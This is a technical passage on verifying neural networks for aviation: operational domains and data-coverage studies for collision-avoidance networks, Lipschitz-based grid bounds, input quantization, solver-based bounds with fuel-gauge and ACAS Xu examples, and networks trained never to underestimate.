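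EASA does not say how to produce these descriptions. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure and apply it to PyCASX, a research collision-avoidance system with one network for vertical advice and another for horizontal advice. They describe how pilots use the system, list its operating conditions, break it into functions, and keep the conditions that matter to each network. They then convert those conditions into the form the network receives. For example, the system operates between 10,000 and 66,000 ft, but the vertical network uses only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. If both can climb or descend at 5,000 ft per minute and the system looks 60 seconds ahead, they can close a gap of at most 10,000 ft, so the procedure limits the altitude difference to that value.

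The domain also includes conditions that the network never receives as inputs, such as the aircraft's ability to climb at 2,000 ft per minute, because good advice depends on whether the aircraft can follow it. Werner and colleagues assume that satellite positions have no error and that pilots react in zero seconds. These assumptions are unrealistic, but the table lists them, so a reviewer can challenge them. The table format cannot express a range that depends on another parameter, so the domain includes every combination of the listed values.

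In two 2026 coverage studies, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at DLR used different ranges for the vertical network. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* studies combinations of inputs, while *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* studies how the data are distributed.

| Parameter | Domain from the PyCASX procedure | Study of combinations | Study of distributions |
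|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | ±10,000 ft | ±1,500 ft | ±2,800 ft |
| Own vertical rate | ±5,000 ft/min | ±3,200 ft/min | ±3,200 ft/min |
| Intruder's vertical rate | ±5,000 ft/min | ±3,200 ft/min, reduced to one value | 0 |
| Time to closest approach or loss of separation | 0 to 60 s | 0 to 60 s | 0 to 40 s |
| Previous advice | Not listed | Nine values, reduced to one | Left out |

The two coverage studies present their exact numbers as less important than the methods they demonstrate. Still, a coverage figure for ±1,500 ft is no evidence about an intruder 2,500 ft above, and a reader who saw only the percentage would not know about that limit.

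### What it costs to cover a domain

EASA suggests dividing the range of each input parameter into bins, so that the domain becomes a grid of cells, and counting the data points in each cell. Ten bins on each of eight inputs make 100 million cells. Covering every cell takes at least that many points, or about 1.9 billion if the points are sampled at random. Doubling the number of bins on every input multiplies the number of cells by 256.

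A computer can run a small network on 100 million inputs within minutes if a formula supplies the correct answers. Testing that many inputs is much harder when each one needs a flight, a detailed simulation or a labelled picture. At one input per second of flight, 100 million inputs take about 28,000 flying hours.

Ten bins may also be too few. On a probe that measures up to 2,000 mm, each bin spans 200 mm, or about two tonnes of fuel in the example tank. One accurate result in a cell that wide is weak evidence about the rest of it. Extending a result from a tested point to nearby inputs requires a limit on how quickly the error can change.

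Dependencies between inputs can sharply reduce the number of cells to cover. If the gauge's eight inputs are all fuel heights measured by probes, a flat fuel surface can produce readings in at most about 43,000 of the 100 million cells, or 0.04%. Noise adds some neighbouring cells. Instead of using the eight-dimensional grid, engineers can also divide fuel level, pitch and roll into 100 bins each, which gives a million cells at a much finer resolution.

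Covering pairs of parameters takes fewer tests, and EASA expects it when applicants evaluate a trained model's performance. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, each with 100 combinations of bins, and about 120 well-chosen tests can cover all 2,800 combinations. These tests cover at most 12% of the combinations of any three parameters, so they could easily miss an error that appears only when the tank is nearly empty, the nose is down and the aircraft is banked.

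### Coverage studies at the German Aerospace Center

Stefani and colleagues check whether data cover every combination of parameters that matters. They first merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They then identify dependencies between parameters, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, divide the rest into bins, and compare the result with the data.

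The grid for the vertical collision-avoidance network has 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical rate, 60 for time and nine for the previous advice, which makes 55,296,000 cells. The intruder's vertical rate and the previous advice are reduced to one bin each, leaving 192,000 cells.

Physics removes more. With the intruder in level flight and the other aircraft limited to 3,200 ft per minute, or 53.3 ft per second, a near-collision within t seconds is possible only if the altitude difference in feet is at most

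min(1,500, 100 + 53.3t)

A vertical separation of 100 ft counts as a near-collision. Stefani and colleagues exclude altitude differences above 633 ft when 10 seconds remain, but keep the whole range when about 26 seconds or more remain. They also remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. These two rules leave 76,416 cells.

The data came from earlier simulations that nobody had designed for coverage. Their 1.97 million rows filled only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 cells (2.62%). The program also lists the empty cells, which is more useful than the percentage because engineers can turn them into new simulated encounters until no cell is empty.

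The reductions need more scrutiny than the paper gives them, because a claim about maximum error has to cover every state in which the component runs. Most of the saving comes from dropping two inputs, and only the final 60% reduction comes from physics. In ACAS Xu, the previous advice helps determine which of the 45 networks runs, so data with only one value for the previous advice would leave most of them untested. If the intruder can also climb or descend at 3,200 ft per minute, the full altitude range matters from about 13 seconds instead of 26. Removing encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart is also questionable, because the network still gives advice in them, and bad advice could turn the aircraft back towards each other.

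Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a filled cell shows only that someone exercised the region, not that the network behaved correctly there. They call the study a proof of concept and leave larger domains to future work.

Their study of distributions asks whether data occur in the right proportions. It compares the share of data in each bin, Q, with the share expected in service, P, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

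D = Σ P ln(P/Q)

D is zero when the data match the target exactly. If the target puts half the data in each of two bins and the actual split is 90% to 10%, D is 0.51. Stefani and colleagues treat values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, though these guidelines are their own, not EASA's. They also use Cramér's V, which is less sensitive to empty bins. They rejected the chi-squared test, which EASA names as an option, because with millions of points it fails data over trivial differences. With 1.97 million points, a bin holding 50.2% of the data would fail against a target of 50%.

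The relative altitudes filled about 90% of their bins but clearly failed with a score of 1.04, because most lay within 500 ft of zero while the target spread across ±2,800 ft. Cramér's V rated the same data "good". The target was an expert's assumption, not a measurement from air traffic, which the researchers say partly explains the failure. The data may therefore have been closer to real encounters than the target was.

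Estimating the average error requires data in the proportions found in service, while searching for the maximum error requires data from every cell of the input range, including rare ones. EASA wants the test data to be both complete and representative, and the simplest way to achieve that is to keep a separate data set for each purpose.

### How a gap in the domain shows itself

Unrepresentative data usually show up as larger errors in service than in development. A gauge tested mostly in cruise might average 10 kg of error on the test set and 60 kg in holding patterns, where the aircraft spends much of its time banked. Engineers can find the mismatch before service by comparing the distribution of each input in the data with its distribution in flight recordings, if they have recordings from the relevant kind of operation.

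Test results can look excellent even when some combinations of inputs were never sampled. Finding these gaps requires dividing the input range into cells and counting the samples in each. In an empty cell, the network's output depends on how training happened to extend the pattern from neighbouring data.

A condition missing from the domain is the hardest gap to find, because coverage checks look for empty cells and a missing condition has no cells. Werner and colleagues criticise an ACAS Xu domain from MLEAP, an EU research project, because its six parameters do not include aircraft type or turning ability. The domain therefore includes helicopters, and data could fill every cell without including an aircraft too sluggish to follow the advice. The fuel indicator on the Tuninter ATR 72 had a similar gap, because its readings could all be within range but the range did not specify which aircraft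 it was for.

Data outside the declared limits are an early warning that the limits may be too narrow. In the study of distributions, the horizontal network's domain limited the intruder's speed to 845 to 868 ft per second, or about 500 to 514 knots, so an intruder at 450 knots would be outside it. The simulated speeds spanned a range more than four times as wide. The study rated this input excellent, but it measured how well the data matched the target only inside the limits.

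A domain can also become wrong after approval, for instance if airlines adopt a fuel less dense than the gauge's range covers. EASA expects applicants to reassess the domain at the end of verification and to plan for monitoring it in service. A monitor on the aircraft can detect a density below the written limit, but not a condition that nobody thought to measure. To find such conditions, people have to investigate flights where the gauge disagreed with the amount of fuel pumped into the tanks.

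## Bounding output and error from a grid of test points

To extend test results from grid points to the inputs between them, an engineer needs a limit on how fast the output can change. *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) presents a verification method based on such a limit. Zakrzewski's US patent 6,473,746, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, filed in 1999, gives the full derivation.

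He asked whether an engineer can find lower and upper bounds on the output f(x) of a frozen network that hold for every x in an input range R, and whether the same can be done for the error f(x) − g(x), where g is the table the network replaces. These bounds may be looser than the true extremes M⁻, M⁺ and E but cannot be tighter.

Finite bounds exist for any network of this kind, including a useless one, so an engineer still has to compare them with the requirement to verify the software. The patent's claims set too weak a standard by counting the software as verified once these bounds "can be determined".

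### A network and the table it replaces

Zakrzewski argued that the networks have a reputation for unpredictability because people confuse training, which can be unpredictable, with running a frozen network, which is predictable. He concluded that certifying a frozen network should be no harder than certifying the table, and that nobody needs to examine the training.

A table and a neural network both compute their output by simple calculations on stored numbers. A table with 33 grid points on each of three axes stores 35,937 values, while a network with three inputs and a single hidden layer of 20 neurons between the inputs and the output stores 101.

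Zakrzewski found one important difference, which is that an engineer can find a table's maximum output by scanning the file but can't find a network's by scanning its weights. Interpolation in a table gives a weighted average of the values at the corners of a cell, so the output can't exceed the largest stored value. He argued that the two are equally certifiable if the engineer can calculate bounds for the network another way.

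The argument holds for the size of the error. A network that provably stays within 5 kg of an approved tank table adds at most 5 kg to the error budget, whatever its weights are. But the argument does not satisfy every DO-178C objective. Reviewers still cannot check the weights, so the applicant must persuade the authority that a bound over the whole range can replace that review. EASA also wants evidence about training, which Zakrzewski considered irrelevant.

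Zakrzewski's restriction to frozen networks has lasted better. In AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), engineers from manufacturers, NASA and the FAA, including Zakrzewski, concluded that the first networks in commercial aviation would not learn in service.

### From the corners to the whole cell

The Lipschitz constant K of a function limits how fast its output can change. For any two inputs v and z,

|f(v) − f(z)| ≤ K × (distance between v and z)

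where the distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Zakrzewski's procedure for the output has five steps:

1. Set a lower and an upper limit for each input, and clip readings to them.
2. Divide each input's range into equal intervals, which cuts R into cells.
3. Run the network at every corner of every cell.
4. Calculate K from the weights, and use it to bound the output inside each cell.
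5. Take the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound over all the cells.

With a single input, take a cell between grid points a and b, a distance Δ apart. For any x in the cell, K gives one limit from each end:

f(x) ≤ f(a) + K(x − a)

f(x) ≤ f(b) + K(b − x)

Averaging the two gives

f(x) ≤ ½(f(a) + f(b)) + KΔ/2

and the lower bound is the same with a minus sign before the last term. With n inputs a cell has 2ⁿ corners, and Zakrzewski averaged over all of them. The half step then becomes the largest possible average distance from a point in the cell to its corners. For a cell with equal sides this is 0.85Δ with two inputs and 1.52Δ with five, so the same grid step leaves a margin three times as wide with five inputs as with one.

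He also offered a version that takes less computation, which replaces the averages with the highest and lowest values on the entire grid. An engineer can tighten the bound in that version by considering only the nearest corner, which with five inputs is never more than 1.12Δ away. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) uses the nearest grid point in this way.

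To bound the error, the engineer evaluates the table at the same corners and takes the difference between its values and the network's outputs. The error cannot change faster than the sum of the network's and the table's growth rates. The table's growth rate comes from the differences between neighbouring entries. Each cell of the test grid must lie within one cell of the table, because the interpolation formula changes at the table's grid lines.

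### Calculating the Lipschitz constant

For a network with one hidden layer, Zakrzewski derived this constant:

K = s × Σₖ |wₖ| × √(Σᵢ wₖᵢ²)

Here wₖᵢ is the weight from input i to neuron k, wₖ is the weight from neuron k to the output, and s is the steepest slope of the function each neuron applies. For the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, s is 1. The formula assumes every neuron changes as fast as it can and all their changes push the output the same way. This rarely happens, so K is usually too large.

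A constant that is too large widens the bounds but leaves them valid. Zakrzewski gave several formulas and advised engineers to calculate them all and keep the lowest result. They can also tighten the bounds by calculating a separate constant for each cell, because in any small cell most neurons are far from their steepest slope.

If the Lipschitz constant K is too small, the guarantee is invalid. Engineers can't estimate K from the slopes between test points, because the function may be steeper somewhere in between. Software that calculates K can also get it wrong. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) checked the estimates from several tools against intervals guaranteed to contain the true constant. On one small network, three tools gave exactly the same estimate because they performed the same steps and made the same floating-point errors. Agreement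 between such tools is therefore weak evidence that their estimate is correct.

Zakrzewski assumed perfect arithmetic in his calculation. He said certification would have to address rounding, though he did not expect it to be a major problem.

### A worked example

Take a network with one input and one neuron,

f(x) = 0.5 + 0.5 tanh(2x − 1)

as a stand-in for the table g(x) = x, with x between 0 and 1. The formula gives K = 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. The table also has a growth rate of 1, so the constant for the error is 2.

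With a grid step of 0.25 there are five test points. The network's outputs there are 0.119, 0.269, 0.500, 0.731 and 0.881, and its errors are 0.119, 0.019, 0, −0.019 and −0.119. The cheaper version, which uses the extremes of the whole grid, gives

lowest output: 0.119 − 1 × 0.125 = −0.006

highest output: 0.881 + 1 × 0.125 = 1.006

largest error: 0.119 + 2 × 0.125 = 0.369

The error falls steadily as x goes from 0 to 1, so its true maximum size is 0.119, at both ends. The guaranteed bound is three times as large. An engineer could get tighter output bounds without any test points, because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, which keeps f between 0 and 1. With a step of 1/32 (33 test points), the error bound falls to 0.119 + 2/64 = 0.150.

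### Using the slopes at the corners

The constant 2 allows for the outputs of the network and the table changing in opposite directions at their maximum rates. Here the two outputs rise together, and the slope of the error is never steeper than 0.58.

This pessimism makes the bound impractical for a fuel gauge. Suppose the gauge has five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and one is the height of the fuel. The mass rises by 20,000 kg over that input's range, so the network and the table each have a growth rate of at least 20,000, and the constant for the error, their sum, is at least 40,000. With a step of 1/32, the average-distance margin is 40,000 × 1.52/32, or about 1,900 kg, even if the network matches the table exactly. Cutting the margin to 20 kg would take about 3,000 points per axis, or 2.6 × 10¹⁷ in total.

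Zakrzewski's refinement uses the gradient, the list of a function's slopes along each input. At every corner the engineer calculates the gradient of the error itself, so that the slopes of the network and the table largely cancel. A second constant, K′, limits how fast that gradient can change. With one input, the bound for a cell is

error ≤ ē + GΔ/2 + K′Δ²/4

where ē is the average error at the two ends of the cell and G is the steepest rise in the error from either end towards the inside. When the grid step halves, the last term falls to a quarter.

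In the example's cell from 0 to 0.25, ē is 0.069. The error has a slope of −0.580 at the left end and −0.214 at the right end, so going inwards it rises only from the right, and G is 0.214. The table is a straight line, so K′ comes from the network alone and is 1.54. The bound is

0.069 + 0.214 × 0.125 + 1.54 × 0.25²/4 = 0.120

| Calculation | Grid step | Test points | Output lies between | Error is at most |
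|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rates, extremes of the whole grid | 1/4 | 5 | −0.006 and 1.006 | 0.369 |
| Growth rates, cell by cell | 1/4 | 5 | 0.069 and 0.931 | 0.319 |
| Gradients at the corners | 1/4 | 5 | 0.072 and 0.928 | 0.120 |
| Growth rates, extremes of the whole grid | 1/32 | 33 | 0.104 and 0.896 | 0.150 |
| Growth rates, cell by cell | 1/32 | 33 | 0.110 and 0.890 | 0.142 |
| True values | | | 0.119 and 0.881 | 0.119 |

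With gradients, five points give a tighter error bound than 33 points without them. The bound nearly matches the true value partly by luck, because the error in that cell curves in the direction the formula assumes, and almost as sharply as K′ allows. Gradients barely improve the output bounds.

### Rounding the inputs to the grid

An engineer doesn't need a Lipschitz constant if every input is rounded to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network. The grid points are then the only possible inputs, and a computer can test them all. Jia and Rinard (2021) used this method in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* for collision-avoidance networks like those of ACAS Xu. They trained their own networks because the original tables were not public.

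For one combination of previous advice and vertical time, the grid has 860,672 points. One processor core ran the larger of the two networks on all of them in 0.87 seconds. Rounding inputs to the grid slows the network by about 2%. Engineers can run the check with the flight code on the flight computer, so the result includes that computer's rounding errors.

The larger network chose the same advice as the table at 98.54% of the points, and the check can list the roughly 12,600 where it did not. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies a remedy that pairs the network with a look-up table so that the combined output is correct at every grid point. The pair took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for horizontal collision avoidance, and more than ten times less for vertical.

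Rounding the input makes the output move in jumps. In the worked example, with a step of 0.25, an input just above 0.125 rounds to 0.25 and the network returns 0.269. The largest error is therefore 0.144, compared with 0.119 without rounding. The jumps matter little when the output is one of five pieces of advice, provided the grid is fine enough. On a gauge for a 20-tonne tank with 33 grid points for height, however, each jump would be about 625 kg.

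### Noisy sensors and an unknown quantity

So far the network and the table have received the same inputs. A network that estimates fuel mass directly from several overlapping sensors has no such table, and its input range is not a rectangle.

Zakrzewski's *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (2002) solves this by placing the grid on the physical state of the tank instead of on the sensor readings. In the patent's example, the state consists of two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel temperature and the size of the acceleration. These five can vary independently, so their possible values form a rectangle. For each state x, a simulation calculates the sensor readings ψ(x) and the true mass g(x). The engineer then compares the network's estimate f(ψ(x)) with g(x) at every grid point and bounds the cells as before. The growth rate of f(ψ(x)) is at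 most the network's growth rate multiplied by that of the simulated sensors.

Sensor noise adds a separate term. If the vector of sensor errors has length at most ζ, it can shift the network's output by at most K × ζ. For the example tank's eight probes, each wrong by up to 2 mm, ζ = √(8 × 2²) = 5.7 mm. One millimetre of fuel weighs about 10 kg, so a network that gives the probes equal weight has K = 10/√8 = 3.5 kg per mm. The noise then adds at most 20 kg, which is also the true worst case. For a network that relied on one probe and ignored the rest, K would be 10 kg per mm and the formula would give 57 kg, although the true worst case would still be 20 kg. A finer grid does not reduce this term, and the error budget must not count the probes' errors a second time.

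*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) described the same structure and presented its method as the first to prove that a network's output is correct, within a tolerance, for every input of interest. Zakrzewski had published his estimator method 17 years earlier, though for much simpler networks. In Yang and Rinard's case study, a network estimates a camera's sideways position and viewing angle from a simulated 32-by-32-pixel picture of a road. The network has 1,024 inputs, but the grid covers only position and angle, which determine the picture.

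Existing methods for bounding a network's output over a region can replace the Lipschitz constant. If the true position in a cell lies between l and u, and the network's output lies between l′ and u′, the error is at most the larger of u′ − l and u − l′. For example, if the true position runs from 10.0 to 10.1 and the output from 9.8 to 10.4, the error is at most 0.4. Even for a perfect network, the formula would give 0.1, the width of the cell, so a tight bound requires small cells.

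### What the grid costs

With 33 points per axis, five quantities need 33⁵, or about 39 million, test points. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, assumed a computer that could evaluate the network and its reference 20 million times a second, so testing every point would take two seconds. With a coarser grid of 21 points per axis, he calculated that the same computer would need just under ten days for ten quantities and more than four hundred billion years for twenty.

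Those times assume a fast reference. If it is a detailed simulation that takes one second per point, the 39 million points take 453 days on one computer. The method therefore works best for small surrogates of tables or quick formulas. For larger problems, Zakrzewski turned to random sampling, which gives a probability instead of a guarantee.

The formulas also cover only one hidden layer. Zakrzewski expected them to extend easily to more layers, and *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, 2002) extended the approach to multilayer networks built from polynomials. It reported that the FAA was then qualifying a software tool based on the approach for flight-control networks. In deeper networks, a simple bound multiplies the layers' constants together. If each of four layers can stretch a change threefold, the combined constant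 is 81, even if the whole network never stretches a change more than tenfold. The margin is then eight times too wide, and with five quantities the engineer needs about 8⁵, or 33,000, times as many points to compensate. Solvers that follow the network's calculation layer by layer can often give tighter bounds.

### When the reference is wrong

Every bound on the error compares the network with g, so it does not cover mistakes in g itself. Suppose engineers prove that a gauge stays within 10 kg of the tank model, and the manufacturer later fits a pump that takes up 50 litres of the tank. Whenever the fuel covers the pump, the model overstates the fuel by about 40 kg. The proof still holds, but the gauge may over-read by up to about 50 kg.

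Zakrzewski acknowledged this dependence and proposed widening the noise limits to cover any difference between the simulated and real sensors. In the eight-probe example, raising the limit from 2 mm to 4 mm increases the noise term from 20 to 40 kg. Wider limits cannot correct a mistake in the simulated mass, such as the missing pump. He also used interpolated tables for the sensors and the mass, so the bound leaves out the difference between the tables and the physical formulas behind them.

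He accepted that certifying such a network may also mean certifying the simulation and the physical sensors. A conventional gauge has the same weakness, because its table usually comes from a similar model of the tank. In either case the engineers have to check the model, for example by pumping weighed amounts of fuel into a real tank at several attitudes and comparing the readings.

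## Bounding output and error with solvers

A grid needs too many test points when the state has many dimensions, and Zakrzewski's formulas cover only one hidden layer. Solvers can bound deeper networks without a grid if the networks use ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, x). Such a network divides its input space into regions, and in each region the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The largest output in a region therefore lies on the region's boundary, where a solver can find it.

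### Writing a network as constraints

A solver treats the weights as fixed numbers and the input as the unknown. The multiplications and additions in each layer are already linear equations, so only the ReLU units need rewriting. Let x be the input of one unit and t its output, and suppose x always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Add a variable z that can only be 0 or 1. Four constraints then describe the unit:

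t ≥ 0

t ≥ x

t ≤ uz

t ≤ x − l(1 − z)

When z is 0, the first and third constraints make t zero, and the second makes x zero or negative. When z is 1, the second and fourth make t equal to x, and the first makes x zero or positive. The constraints therefore allow exactly the outputs the unit can produce. A problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables is called a mixed-integer linear program. Airlines solve such programs to schedule crews, so good commercial solvers exist.

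A small network shows the benefit:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

In plain interval arithmetic, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because y equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. The computed interval is three times as wide as the true range because it combines the first unit's output at x = 0 with the second's at x = 2.

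In the solver's version, the first unit needs no yes-or-no variable, because its input is never negative and its output is x. The second unit has l = −1 and u = 1, so its output t and yes-or-no variable z must satisfy t ≥ 0, t ≥ x − 1, t ≤ z and t ≤ x − z. The solver maximises y = x − t. If z = 0, then t is 0 and x is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If z = 1, then t is x − 1 and y is exactly 1. The maximum is therefore 1, and minimising y in the same way gives 0.

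To bound an error, the engineer adds the reference to the same program. If the reference is g(x) = x/2, the solver maximises y − x/2 and then x/2 − y, and finds a maximum error of 0.5 at x = 1. The ranges alone give a looser bound of 1, since the network and the reference both range from 0 to 1. The solver's bound is tighter because it requires both to use the same x.

When the reference function is curved, the solver needs straight-line bounds above and below it. For x² between 1 and 15, *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* uses five segments below the curve and four above, which stay within 2% of the function's range. The solver may choose any value between the bounds, so the calculated maximum error can be too large but not too small.

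### Bound propagation, and branch and bound

Trying every combination of yes-or-no values is infeasible for a network with hundreds of units, so modern tools calculate bounds quickly and divide the problem only where those bounds are too loose.

In bound propagation, the tool replaces each ReLU unit with one straight line above it and one below, and carries these lines through the network as expressions in x. For the second unit in the example, the line above joins the two ends of the unit's range, which gives t ≤ x/2. The line below can have any slope a between 0 and 1, which gives t ≥ a(x − 1). Substituting both into y = x − t gives

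x/2 ≤ y ≤ x − a(x − 1)

The lower bound on y is 0, which is exact. The upper bound depends on the slope a. A slope of 0 gives 2, 0.5 gives 1.5, and 1 gives the exact bound, 1. The tool α,β-CROWN adjusts such slopes throughout the network to tighten the bound, much as training adjusts weights.

If the bound is still too loose, the tool uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each one separately. Suppose the tool had stopped at a slope of 0 and an upper bound of 2. It could split the second unit into an "off" case, where x is at most 1 and y equals x, and an "on" case, where y equals 1. Both cases give an upper bound of 1.

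A solver could also split the input range. With plain interval arithmetic, the piece from x = 1 to x = 1 + w gives an upper bound of 1 + w, so getting within 0.01 of the true maximum takes pieces 0.01 wide. Splitting inputs works well for networks with few inputs, while splitting units suits networks with thousands of inputs.

The tool saves the most work on parts of the range that it doesn't need to split further. Suppose the limit on a gauge's error is 40 kg. If the bound for one part is 33 kg, the tool doesn't need to check any combination of units within that part. If the bound for another part is 52 kg, the tool splits that part again. If running the network at some point gives an error of 43 kg, the tool reports that point as a counterexample and stops.

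A solver that runs out of time still produces a usable result. If the worst error it has found is 31 kg and the highest bound on the error in any remaining part of the input domain is 44 kg, the maximum error lies between the two. The engineer should quote 44 kg as the guarantee.

### The neural fuel gauge

*Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, by Sidrane and colleagues at Stanford University, applies mixed-integer programming to a neural network that serves as a fuel gauge. The network estimates fuel mass from the readings of nine pressure sensors and three measurements of acceleration. It has three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 12 units, with about 3,300 weights and biases in total.

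As in Zakrzewski's method for estimators, the calculation covered physical states, here fuel mass, roll, pitch and ambient air pressure, and a simulated tank model turned them into sensor readings. The reading of a pressure sensor is

p = max(h − s, 0) × ρa/c + P + noise

where h is the height of the fuel surface, s the height of the sensor, ρ the fuel density, a the acceleration, c a scaling constant and P the ambient pressure. The model also allows for the wings bending under load. It fixes the total acceleration at 10 m/s², so the bound does not cover a steady 30° banked turn, in which the acceleration is about 11.3 m/s².

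The researchers took the fuel heights from tables calculated from a computer drawing of the tank. The tables divided the problem into 7,488 cells, which the researchers solved independently. Building the constraints took several minutes, so they built them once for the whole range and then narrowed them for each cell. They also took random samples in each cell and restricted the solver to errors larger than the largest one they had found, which saved up to 16% of the time. The whole calculation took 1.52 hours on five servers with 148 processor cores.

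The maximum error was between 5% and 10% in most cells and about 15% in the worst cell. If those percentages are of a full tank, the worst error in a 20-tonne tank would be about 3 tonnes, 15 times the 200 kg limit in the fuel-gauge example. The gauge was a research demonstration and would not be acceptable on an aircraft. The calculation showed that the worst errors were in one corner of the range of roll and pitch, where more training data might help.

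Random testing alone would have made the gauge look much more accurate. The researchers took 63,000 samples at each fuel level and found errors well below the solver's bounds. To check whether the straight-line approximations had inflated the bounds, they ran the solver's worst cases through the original tank model and the network. The resulting errors almost matched the bounds, so the network really did make errors nearly as large as the bounds, which the random samples had missed.

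The guarantee covers noise of up to three standard deviations in each of the 12 sensor readings, but sensor noise has no hard limit. Under the assumed normal distribution, one reading stays within that range 99.73% of the time, and all 12 do so 0.9973¹² = 96.8% of the time. At one estimate per second, about 115 estimates an hour would fall outside the guarantee, though many of them could still be accurate. Allowing 6.5 standard deviations would leave out only about one estimate in a billion, but it would increase the maximum error, and few engineers could show that real sensor noise follows a normal distribution that far out.

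### Proofs about ACAS Xu and other aerospace networks

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published proofs about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using a solver called Reluplex that extended the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex let units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repaired them one at a time, and split a unit into "on" and "off" cases only when the repairs kept failing. The researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should have, including that "no action" never has the lowest cost when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

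Those networks are now easy to verify. In the competition of July 2026, the organisers ran 13 tools on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Each question gave a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and a tool had to prove the condition or find an input that broke it. ACAS Xu had 186 questions, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, answered all of them, often in two to five seconds. A deliberately simple tool that used bound propagation without branching proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

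The table counts the proofs and counterexamples that α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, produced for several aerospace networks. It includes two sets of image classifiers for comparison.

| Questions about | Inputs to the network | Questions | Proved | Counterexamples | Tools that answered all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 3 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 9 |
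| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 400 to 800 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 7 |
| Large Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Small photographs in 200 classes | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

Counterexamples show that 47 of the 186 properties stated for ACAS Xu, about a quarter, are false for at least one encounter. The other 139 were proved, but none of the 186 limits how far the networks' costs may differ from those in the tables they replaced, so the proofs do not establish a maximum error.

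The taxiing questions come closer to bounding error. The controller is a neural network that uses camera pictures to keep an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. The researchers approximated the controller with a set of linear formulas, and each question is whether the network's output stays within a stated margin of one formula. They added a few layers to the network to calculate the difference between its output and the formula. An engineer could use the same method to compare a network with a look-up table or any other reference made of straight-line pieces.

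Collins Aerospace supplied the networks that estimate a component's remaining life, as a realistic example for future avionics. Some of the checks test whether the estimate stays in an expected range for given input ranges. Others test whether it stays stable or moves in the right direction when a few sensor readings change slightly from their values in a recorded case.

The competition's tools give yes-or-no answers, but an engineer who wants a numerical bound can find one by bisection. If the largest output lies between 0 and 20,000 kg, checking whether it exceeds 10,000 kg halves the interval, and 12 such checks narrow it to about 5 kg. If the requirement sets a limit, one check is enough.

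### Surrogates that never underestimate

For some functions, an error in one direction is dangerous and an error in the other is only inconvenient. If a program underestimates the distance an aircraft needs to stop, the crew may land on a runway that is too short, whereas an overestimate may make them divert without need. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) describes how to train a network that never underestimates the reference function it approximates.

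Their method requires a reference that never decreases when an input increases. Stopping distance behaves this way as landing speed rises. Suppose the reference is v²/4 metres for a speed of v metres per second, and consider speeds from 65 to 70. The reference gives 1,056 m at 65 and 1,225 m at 70. The developers require the network to give at least 1,225 m at the lower speed, 65. If the network also never decreases, then at 67 m/s

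network at 67 ≥ network at 65 ≥ 1,225 ≥ reference at 67 = 1,122

The same argument holds at every speed in the interval. Gauffriau and colleagues call such pairs of inputs and required values "majoring points". With several inputs, the intervals become boxes, and the network's output at a box's lowest corner must be at least the value from its highest corner.

To ensure that the network never decreases, the researchers allow only weights that are zero or positive and an activation function that never decreases. ReLU meets this condition, but with such weights it can only produce curves that bend upwards, so they used tanh. Training penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. This doesn't guarantee that the network never underestimates, but the majoring points are finite in number, so a computer can check them all afterwards without a solver.

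The guarantee makes the network less accurate. In the example, the network overestimates by at least 169 m at 65 m/s. Intervals of 1 m/s reduce this minimum to 33 m but need five times as many points, and the number of boxes multiplies with each added input. The researchers therefore start with one large box and split it only where the reference varies too much. A look-up table of the points would give the same guarantee with smaller overestimates, but the network can use several orders of magnitude less memory.

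Few references change in a consistent direction with every input. For example, fuel mass rises with each probe's height but not steadily with pitch. Ordinary training does not produce networks with this property either. In a new set of 50 competition problems that tested whether the outputs of ACAS Xu networks change in a consistent direction, the tools found counterexamples to all 50.

A solver can also help prevent underestimates, whatever the reference's shape. If it proves that a surrogate never underestimates the stopping distance by more than 30 m, adding 30 m to every output ensures that the surrogate never underestimates it at all. This method is simpler than special training, but it adds the full 30 m even where the surrogate was already accurate.

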